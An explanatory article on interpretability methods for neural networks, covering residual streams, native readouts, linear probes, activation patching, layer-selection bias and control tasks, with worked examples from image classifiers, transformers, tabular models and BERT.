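# Reading a neural network's intermediate layers, and comparing them with human responses

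## What does a network compute at each layer, and what does it mean to read a layer?

An artificial neural network is a chain of mathematical functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own stored constants, called weights, and outputs a new list. The list that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden state. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights in small steps over many examples until the last layer's output is close to the right answers.

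Most people who use a network look only at those last numbers, but researchers have long been interested in the ones in between. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word (mentioned in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A person who answers a question also leaves traces of the process, such as a delay or a change in brain activity, and researchers study hidden states partly because they hope to match them to these human traces.

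### An image classifier

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes an image classifier with 34 layers. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture in steps of two pixels. Each filter covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels and gives a high number where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. The output is the first hidden state, a grid of 112 by 112 places with 64 numbers at each.

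In later layers the grid shrinks to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 places a side, while the numbers at each place increase from 64 to 512, so position becomes coarser as the description of each place becomes richer. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014, in a similar network, that early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. The classifier then averages each of the 512 numbers over the 49 remaining places, and a last layer turns these averages into 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet collection of photographs. The category with the highest score is the network's answer.

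What He and colleagues changed was the job of the layers in the middle. Without the change, extra depth did harm: a plain 34-layer network put the wrong category first for 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. They then added the input of each pair of layers back on to the pair's output,

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

so that the layers only had to compute a correction $F(x)$ to what they received. With these shortcuts the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%, and the deeper network now beat the shallower one (27.88%).

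### A language transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, use the same kind of addition from the first layer to the last. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The rest of the computation forms a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page on interpretability, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which the last column ends in the prediction "trumpet".

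The running vector in a column is the residual stream at that position, and every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from other columns, as a weighted sum over the current position and the earlier ones, never the later ones. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. With $a_\ell$ for what attention adds at layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the feed-forward block adds,

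$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the original embedding $h_0$ plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

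The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. If each word of the Miles Davis prompt were one token, the vectors from a forward pass predicting one word would contain 32 × 4 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers.

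After the last layer come three more operations. Normalisation puts the final vector on a standard scale. In the version that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

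(Llama 2 and others skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square.) Next the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised vector into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$s = \mathrm{LN}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "trumpet", "horn" and "piano", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

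The network makes such a prediction at every position, but only the last position can draw on the whole input, so a chatbot's next token comes from there. To produce a longer reply, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

### Readouts

A readout is any rule that turns a hidden state into an answer or a set of probabilities. A language model's native readout, the one it is trained with, consists of normalisation, unembedding and softmax, and normally runs only on the final layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the first two steps the model's "final linear readout". This is slightly loose, because normalisation divides the vector by its own spread, which is not a linear operation. To read other layers, researchers use a probe or a lens. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on the frozen network's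 hidden states. A lens expresses a hidden state as scores over the model's vocabulary.

The native readout is easier to apply to earlier layers in a transformer than in the image classifier. A transformer's hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the readout works on a vector from layer 10 as well as one from layer 32, though the result may not be informative. The classifier's readout needs 512 averages, but an early layer has only 64 numbers per place, so averaging over places gives only 64.

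A readout can help answer three questions that are easily confused: what the network outputs, what information a hidden state contains, and what information later layers use.

A model's hidden states can contain much more information than its answers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models that handle both images and text pictures of three to ten simple objects, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a gray rubber cube in the image?" Each answer carries a single bit. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the colour, size and material of the object asked about, and also those of background objects that no question had mentioned. Accuracy was near ceiling at the best-performing layer, though position was harder to recover. The two logits for "yes" and "no" contained much less information, mainly signs of whether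 the experimenters had blurred the picture or added noise to it.

Sometimes a layer contains the right answer but the model's output is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures this gap for yes/no questions about cause and effect by subtracting the accuracy of the model's own answers from the accuracy of a linear readout at a chosen layer. If the readout were right on 90 questions in 100 and the answers on 60, the gap would be 0.3. The paper's criterion for saying that a hidden state "encodes" an answer has two parts. The same readout must reverse when the experimenters reverse the causal direction in an otherwise near-identical question, and two control readouts must stay at chance. Without such conditions, the readout's accuracy might come from the wording of the questions.

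Decoding a variable from a layer does not show that later layers use it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network on Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Linear probes could decode many variables of each task from the network's hidden states. But when the experimenters removed the directions the probes had found, performance changed little, or about as much as when they removed random directions. So the network's performance did not depend on this information, at least not in the form the probes had found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

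To find out whether a network uses the information in a hidden state, researchers must change that state and observe the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain the common method, activation patching, with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the later layers used the information in that hidden state about the place. If the output does not move, researchers usually conclude that the information was elsewhere.

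The second conclusion is less certain than the first. Hu and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on both the part changed and how the rest of the system responds, and in language models later components can partly compensate for the removal of earlier ones. A failed readout is also weak evidence. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", notes that researchers routinely apply linear decoders to both brains and networks, though different systems may use different formats. A linear probe may therefore find nothing because the information is in a format it cannot decode.

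### Surprisal, divergence and depth

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was for a model. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that occurred, so with logarithms to base 2, a word that had probability 0.25 has a surprisal of

$$-\log_2 0.25 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Surprisal rises by one bit each time a word's probability halves, and a word that was certain has a surprisal of zero. Papers that use natural logarithms report different numbers for the same surprisal. When a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add because their probabilities multiply. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 have surprisals of 1 and 2 bits, so the word has a probability of 0.125 and a surprisal of 3 bits. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) compute surprisal this way at every layer of twelve language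 models, so each word has one surprisal per layer in each model.

To compare whole sets of probabilities, say a middle layer's with the final layer's, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprisal that comes from relying on probabilities $Q$ when the outcomes in fact follow $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets agree and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so a paper has to state which is which.

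Networks also differ in their number of layers. The twelve models that Hayakawa and Saggion study have between 28 and 80. Relative depth adjusts for this difference by dividing a layer's position by the number of layers, so that 0 is the input and 1 is the output. Layer 20 is at 0.71 in the shallowest of these models and 0.25 in the deepest. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) uses models with 6 to 64 layers, groups the layers into five bands of relative depth, and averages within each band. Relative depth is convenient, but two networks have not necessarily done comparable work at the same relative depth.

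### The human side of the comparison

The simplest human measure is choice, or which option a person picks, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. Response time is the interval between when a question appears and when the person answers. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) also uses finer measures of what people do during that interval, such as the path of the mouse towards the chosen option and the use of the backspace key. Reading time is how long a person spends on each word. Researchers measure it by tracking the eyes, by having the reader press a button to bring up the next word, or, in the Maze task, by timing the choice between two possible continuations of a sentence. Brain recordings measure activity while a person looks, listens or reads, either as voltage on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or as changes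 in blood oxygen (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). Language researchers often use an EEG signal called the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

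## Why is accuracy usually scored from the final layer only?

Researchers normally measure a network's accuracy by running it on a set of questions and counting how many of the last layer's answers are right. They use the last layer because training adjusts the weights to improve its output, it is the only layer with a built-in readout, and its output is what users receive. They also avoid having to fit an extra readout or choose a layer, a choice that could let them pick whichever layer makes the results look best. Several of these reasons do not apply to some kinds of network.

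### Where training applies the loss

The loss is the number that the optimisation procedure reduces. For classifiers and language models, it is usually the average surprisal of the right answer, computed from the final layer's probabilities. The procedure works backwards from the loss to adjust the weights of every layer, so early layers learn whatever helps the last layer. It doesn't favour hidden states at layer 10 that the unembedding could already turn into the right word. If the native readout does badly there, the layer may still be supplying what later layers need.

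An experiment on a small image classifier gives an idea of how much the placement of the loss matters. In *Adaptive AI*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) took a model that sorts photographs into 100 categories and added three early exits, which are small classifiers attached partway through the network. In one version, they trained the network with only its last classifier, froze it, and then trained the early exits one at a time. In the other, they trained all four exits together by minimising the sum of their losses.

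| Exit | Share of the full computation | Accuracy, early exits added to a frozen network | Accuracy, all exits trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 21.4% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 39.8% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 55% | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| 4 (final) | 100% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

Joint training raised the third exit's accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and barely lowered the final exit's. Crupi and colleagues attribute the gain to the early layers, which could adapt to the early exits only when they were trained on the loss from those exits. Some of the gap may instead come from longer training, because the exits on the frozen network had 20 passes through the training images and the jointly trained ones had 400. Both networks scored about 80% at the final exit, so that score alone would not distinguish them.

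### One layer, two decoders

If only the final layer has a native readout, a researcher who wants to score layer 5 must either borrow that readout or train a new one. The two options can give very different results, as *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (2025) showed for TabPFN, a transformer for tables. TabPFN takes in labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, together with unlabelled ones, and predicts the missing labels in a single forward pass. Küken, Purucker and Hutter froze a 12-layer version and read each layer with both the original decoder (TabPFN's native readout) and a separate decoder of the same design, trained for that layer on about 820,000 synthetic datasets.

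On 34 small classification tasks, decoders trained for a particular layer far outperformed the final layer's decoder when it was applied to that layer. Both received the same hidden states, so the difference came entirely from the decoders. Küken and colleagues report that layers as early as the fifth matched the final layer when they had their own decoders.

Stopping early matched the full network only roughly, and only on average. The study measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the model could stop as soon as its predictions were fairly confident, the loosest setting stopped it at layer 5.3 on average, with an AUC of 0.861 against 0.886 for the full network. On a larger dataset called phoneme, stopping at layer 5 gave 0.877, while running all 12 layers gave 0.969. So on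 some tasks, the later layers improved the predictions substantially beyond what any decoder at layer 5 had achieved.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) found the same mismatch across six tabular models. In two of them, the original decoder kept improving over a stretch of layers where the layer-specific decoders had stopped improving. These layers seem to have rearranged information into the form the final decoder needs more than they added to it.

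The gap is much smaller in a newer model, TabPFN-3. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026, *When Does Depth Help?*) scored it on 72 datasets, using both its native decoder and linear classifiers fitted at each layer. At layer 2 of 24 (numbered from 0), the native decoder reached 80.4% accuracy and the linear classifier 82.2%. At the last layer, the native decoder was ahead, with 87.4% to the linear classifier's 85.6%. Accuracy therefore rose 7.0 points between these layers with the native decoder and 3.4 points with the linear classifiers. TabPFN-3's decoder compares each unlabelled row with the labelled rows as they are represented at the same layer, which may make it less dependent on the last layer's format.

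The reversal also shows that a fitted readout's accuracy is not an upper limit on the information in a layer. Gong and colleagues fitted theirs on half of the unlabelled rows of each dataset (whose true labels they knew), and a different classifier or more data might have done better. A figure for "the accuracy of layer 5" is incomplete without the readout that produced it. This also applies to the final layer, but there the native readout is an obvious default.

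### What users receive, and what the researcher fits

A person who asks a chatbot a question gets the final output. If a probe could have found the right answer at layer 20 but the model prints a wrong one, the user still gets the wrong answer. This is the strongest reason to score the final layer when deciding whether to rely on a system, and no result about intermediate layers weakens it.

Scoring only the final layer assumes that the final layer produces the output. Crupi and colleagues designed their classifier to stop at the first exit whose top category has a probability above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, about half of the test images reached the last exit. The classifier scored 79.5%, compared with 80.3% when it always used the last exit, and needed 41% fewer operations. The accuracy that matters to its users is 79.5%, which includes answers from four depths.

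The argument against extra parameters is that a fitted readout can learn part of the task itself, so its score can depend little on the network's training. A linear probe that answers a yes/no question from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values, which it learns from labelled examples. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) fitted probes to six networks pretrained on EEG recordings and to copies of the same networks with random weights. The random copy did as well or better for three of the six networks at recognising sleep stages, and for three of the six at recognising emotions.

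A native readout has fitted parameters too, hundreds of millions of them in a large language model. They come from the network's own training, and nobody adjusts them to the test's labels, so a final-layer score reflects only what the network could already do before the test.

### The best of 48 layers

A 48-layer network offers 48 scores, and a researcher who reports the highest will tend to select a lucky one. Suppose the test has 100 yes/no questions and every layer is only guessing, so that the true accuracy is 0.50 throughout. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one layer's score, is

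$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

Any particular layer has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, above 0.60. If the layers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 48 does so is $1 - 0.977^{48}$, or about 67%. The largest of 48 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.23, so the expected score of the best layer is

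$$0.50 + 2.23 \times 0.05 \approx 0.61.$$

The best layer thus appears to be 11 percentage points better than guessing even though it has no information. This inflation would grow only slowly with the number of layers, from about 0.08 with 12 layers to 0.12 with 80. Using 1,000 questions instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.016 and the inflation from 48 layers to about 0.035.

In a real network, the layers' errors are correlated, because the layers are all scored on the same questions and, in a transformer, all add to the same residual stream. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 0.11 to about 0.035. The error that all layers share raises or lowers the final layer's score too, so it gives no layer an advantage.

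Measurements support this, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports scores that change smoothly with depth in several language models. The top three candidate layers differ by less than 0.015 in every model, and by only 0.0006 in Mistral 7B, so choosing among them can add very little. The effect was larger in the EEG networks. Jeon and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a stage of a network, by its test score and by its score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score gave a higher test score, by 0.034 on average and 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate stage beat the output stage when chosen on test data but fell behind it when chosen on validation data. In one model, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. That result came from a test for Alzheimer's disease with 159 short recordings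 from only four people, so chance could have had a large effect.

These differences somewhat overstate the inflation because they also include any loss from choosing a layer that really is worse, which can happen with a small validation set.

### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

The remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and report its score on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a 32-layer model. It selects the layer that performs best in five-fold cross-validation within the training data, then evaluates that layer on separate test sets.

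Where data are scarce, cross-validation can supply the test score as well. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares the hidden states of 24 language models with fMRI recordings of people thinking up unusual uses for objects. Its main scores come from each model's best layer, and a further analysis estimates how much this flatters the models:

1. Divide the people into five groups.
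2. Find the layer that best matches four of the groups.
3. Score that layer on the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has been the fifth, then redo everything with 20 different divisions and average.

The scores fell by a median of 0.13, about a third of their original value, but the drop varied widely between models. The score of the best-matching layer fell from 0.565 to 0.557 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and from 0.278 to 0.011 in the tiny Gemma-3-270M. This is expected because chance seldom changes which layer scores highest when one is clearly ahead, but accounts for most of the highest score when none is. The paper's main finding, that larger models match the recordings better, still held after the correction.

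Researchers can also fix the layers before looking at any results. In 2019, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, assigned each part of their network CORnet-S to a particular visual area of the brain in advance. For the networks they compared it with, they searched for the layer that best predicted each area, so the choice of layer could only have helped its rivals. (They did still pick the best time point for CORnet-S.)

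Choosing a layer on some data and scoring it on the rest still leaves researchers with other choices. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) selects its probe's layer on two runs and scores it on a third, but says that the fixed setting for its main analysis was chosen after looking at those results. Researchers who score only the final layer have similar freedom to choose prompts, model versions and metrics. Holding data back is a better response to the risk of picking a favourable layer than ignoring the other layers.

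### Networks with several outputs, or none of the right kind

Some networks have a loss at more than one depth. This is called deep supervision, and the jointly trained classifier above is an example. With $K$ exits, the training loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k \mathcal{L}_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss at exit $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Each exit with a weight above zero then has its own native readout and its own share of the training, so the last one is no longer special on either count.

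Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained small networks of this kind to predict physical quantities and found that the best exit was often not the last. However, which exit does best depends partly on the weight given to each one. For predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting, a middle exit did best when the researchers set the weights by hand. When training adjusted the weights as well, nearly all the weight moved to the last exit, and the error was lower than with the hand-set weights.

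Bagrow and Bongard's results raise a similar selection problem, because they reported the exit with the lowest test error, which gave their networks several chances where an ordinary network had one. They then tested the chosen exits on fresh data for two of their three real-world datasets, and the advantage remained. The third dataset was too small for this test.

Self-supervised vision models raise a different difficulty because they learn from images without category labels. Masked autoencoders, for example, learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. They output pixels, which can't be scored as right or wrong about whether the image shows a dog. To measure accuracy, researchers either fit a classifier to the frozen hidden states or add a classifier and retrain the whole network. Jeon and colleagues note that masked autoencoders rank differently under the two procedures. If every layer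 needs a fitted readout, there is little reason to score only the last one.

Even networks that output categories may need a fitted readout when researchers compare them with people. In the human data Kubilius and colleagues used, participants chose which of two objects they had seen, drawn from a set of 24, while the networks gave scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories. The researchers therefore fitted a 24-way classifier to the layer just before the output, using 2,160 images, and compared its answers on 240 other images with the participants' answers. The result measures how closely the network and classifier together match human behaviour.

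### What the score covers

A final-layer score measures how often a network gives the right answer under the test conditions, using the readout it was trained with. It doesn't measure any difference between the information in the hidden states and the model's answer, or the layer at which the answer first became available.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives an example of how wide the gap can be. The experimenters injected a disturbance into a language model's hidden states and asked the model to locate it. At one setting, the model answered correctly 37.7% of the time, while a probe on layer 24 was right 83.1% of the time. Scoring only the answers would have missed much of the information in the hidden states. The model's low score at that setting does not show a general inability to report what its hidden states contained, because its answers were right 89.6% of the time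 with a better choice of where and how strongly to inject the disturbance.

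## How is a probe trained, and what does its accuracy show?

If a probe predicts the right labels for new inputs, a classifier of that kind can recover the labels from the layer it was trained on. But the probe may have learned much of the task during its own training, and the network may not use the information. Most refinements of the method since 2016 address one of these two objections.

### Fitting and testing

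Fitting and testing a probe takes five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights stay the same throughout.
2. Run each labelled input through it once and save the hidden state at every layer.
3. For each layer separately, fit a linear classifier to part of the saved hidden states.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out data.
5. Plot accuracy against depth.

Saving the hidden states saves time because fitting a probe goes through the data many times. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through one network but read the saved hidden states for 6,000 a second from disk.

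For a hidden state $h_k$ at layer $k$, the probe computes a weighted sum of its entries for each possible label, adds a constant, and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k).$$

Fitting means choosing $W_k$ and $b_k$ to minimise the average surprisal of the right labels $y_i$ over $N$ examples, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}\!\left(h_k^{(i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert W_k \rVert^2.$$

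This loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor solution. A probe with its own hidden layers does not have that guarantee.

Linear probes can still be large. With 2,048 numbers per hidden state and 1,000 categories, the probe has 1,000 × 2,049, or about two million, adjustable values. That is enough to memorise many training examples, so only accuracy on held-out data is informative. The split also needs care. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models several questions about each picture and made noisy copies of it, so they kept everything derived from one picture in the same part of the data. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising scenes from its training set.

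### Probes on an image classifier

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. One network they studied was ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the image classifier that He and colleagues introduced. Because the hidden states in its early layers have so many entries, they first averaged each channel over all grid positions. They then trained probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the input and from the output of each of 16 blocks of layers.

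| Where the probe was fitted | Numbers per image | Error at first block | Error at last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 | – |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Some of this improvement probably comes from the growing number of values the probe receives, from three average colour values at the input to 2,048 at the end. But that can't be the whole explanation, because between blocks 8 and 13 the number of values stays the same and the error still falls by a third. The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, at block 8, where the number of values doubles. The steady fall in error surprised Alain and Bengio, because the training loss applied only to the last layer.

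Probes can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the network's output. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and added a shortcut past the first half. The network could then be trained, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

Barez and colleagues date the most productive period of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued a wide range of information in hidden states. Much of that work concerned language.

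### Why decoding gets easier when no information is added

It may seem odd that a label is easier to recover from a late layer than from the input. The network's weights are the same for every input, so whatever a layer contains about this particular input must have come through the layer before. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the label, $H_k$ the hidden state at layer $k$, and $I$ the mutual information (the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average), then

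$$I(Y; H_{k+1}) \le I(Y; H_k).$$

Mutual information measures everything that any decoder, however complicated, could extract from a layer. The part that a linear probe can extract, using a weighted sum of the layer's activations, can increase even while mutual information falls.

Suppose the input is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when they differ. No linear probe on the input can get all four cases right. Such a probe answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. To be right about (1,0) and (0,1), it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, and to be right about (0,0), it needs $b \le 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, and the probe wrongly answers "yes" for (1,1).

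Now let a layer compute

$$u = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad v = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

The sum $u + v$ is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe on $u$ and $v$ is always right. Yet the layer has lost information, because (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same hidden state. The hidden state carries 1.5 bits, down from 2 in the input.

The inequality applies to the whole hidden state, but a probe normally reads only part of it. In a transformer, attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector at one position can contain more information about the input at layer 10 than at layer 1. If a probe at a single position becomes more accurate with depth, the information may have become easier to decode there, or attention may have brought it there from other positions.

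### Grammar and meaning in BERT

The best-known study from this period, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), examined BERT, a 2018 transformer whose attention covers the words on both sides of each position. It tested whether BERT's layers follow the order of older language software, which processed grammar before meaning. The labelling tasks came from *What do you learn from context?* (2019). Among these tasks, part-of-speech tagging marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Named-entity labelling sorts names into people, places and organisations. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, such as Mary as the pusher in "Mary pushed John". Coreference resolution determines whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

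Tenney and colleagues gave each probe all the layers up to a given depth, rather than one layer at a time, and measured how much each extra layer helped. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer of a task is

$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}.$$

For example, suppose the score is 70 from the input embeddings alone and rises to 80, 88 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×8 + 3×2)/20 = 1.6.

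Across the layers, the tasks followed the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, then coreference. Individual sentences did not always follow it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified Toronto's semantic role before its entity type. By layers 2–3, they had identified Toronto as the thing being acted on, but their label for it changed from a place to an organisation (the team) only between layers 3 and 7.

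Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. They argued that tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, as well as in whether they concern grammar or meaning. For coreference and three other tasks, the expected layer rose when they included examples with the relevant words farther apart, possibly because attention needs several layers to connect distant words.

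This can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose parsing has an expected layer of 3 for short distances and 6 for long ones, and named entities have 4 and 7. Parsing is earlier in both cases. But if 90% of the parsing examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short, the averages are 5.7 for parsing and 4.3 for entities. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern for these two tasks in the 12-layer BERT. When they held distance fixed, parsing came before named entities at every range, which is the textbook order.

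By varying the mix of distances, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, so the measurements still ruled out about 96% of them. Some differences between tasks therefore hold regardless of sentence length, but a single published ranking depends partly on which sentences the researchers used. The general pattern has held up better than the exact ranking. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an emerging consensus that language models process syntax before meaning, and partly confirms it with a different, geometric method.

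### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The simplest check, which Jeon and colleagues applied to EEG networks, is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio tested a small digit classifier before training and found that the probe's error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer. A random non-linear layer gives a linear probe new combinations of the input, much as $u$ and $v$ did above, though the random combinations aren't designed. So a low error on a trained network is evidence about its training only if the probe does worse on the untrained copy.

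Testing the probe on an untrained copy of the network does not measure how much the probe could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving the probe a second task with arbitrary answers. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using hidden states from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to learn them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

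A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was

$$97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0.$$

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the arbitrary tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It could memorise nearly all the tags, yet it gained only 0.1 points on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

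Comparing layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also give a different result. The table gives the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained recurrent layer. The figures for random tags can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
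| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

By accuracy alone, layer 2 is worse than layer 1 and barely better than an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 and the untrained layer do well partly because they can identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. The word is harder to identify at layer 2, so a probe that reaches 96.6% there has to rely more on what the network computed from context. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. The drop from 71.2% to 65.2% directly shows only that words are harder to identify at layer 2, so selectivity does not measure how richly a layer represents grammar.

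Critics agreed that a control was needed but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb), while in the control task each word always has the same tag. The best probe for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the two tasks differ in more than whether they are linguistic.

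*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, got 74.48% of the random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the misleading result to the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. That assumption is false because the labels depend on the identity of the word, and hidden states contain plenty of information about that.

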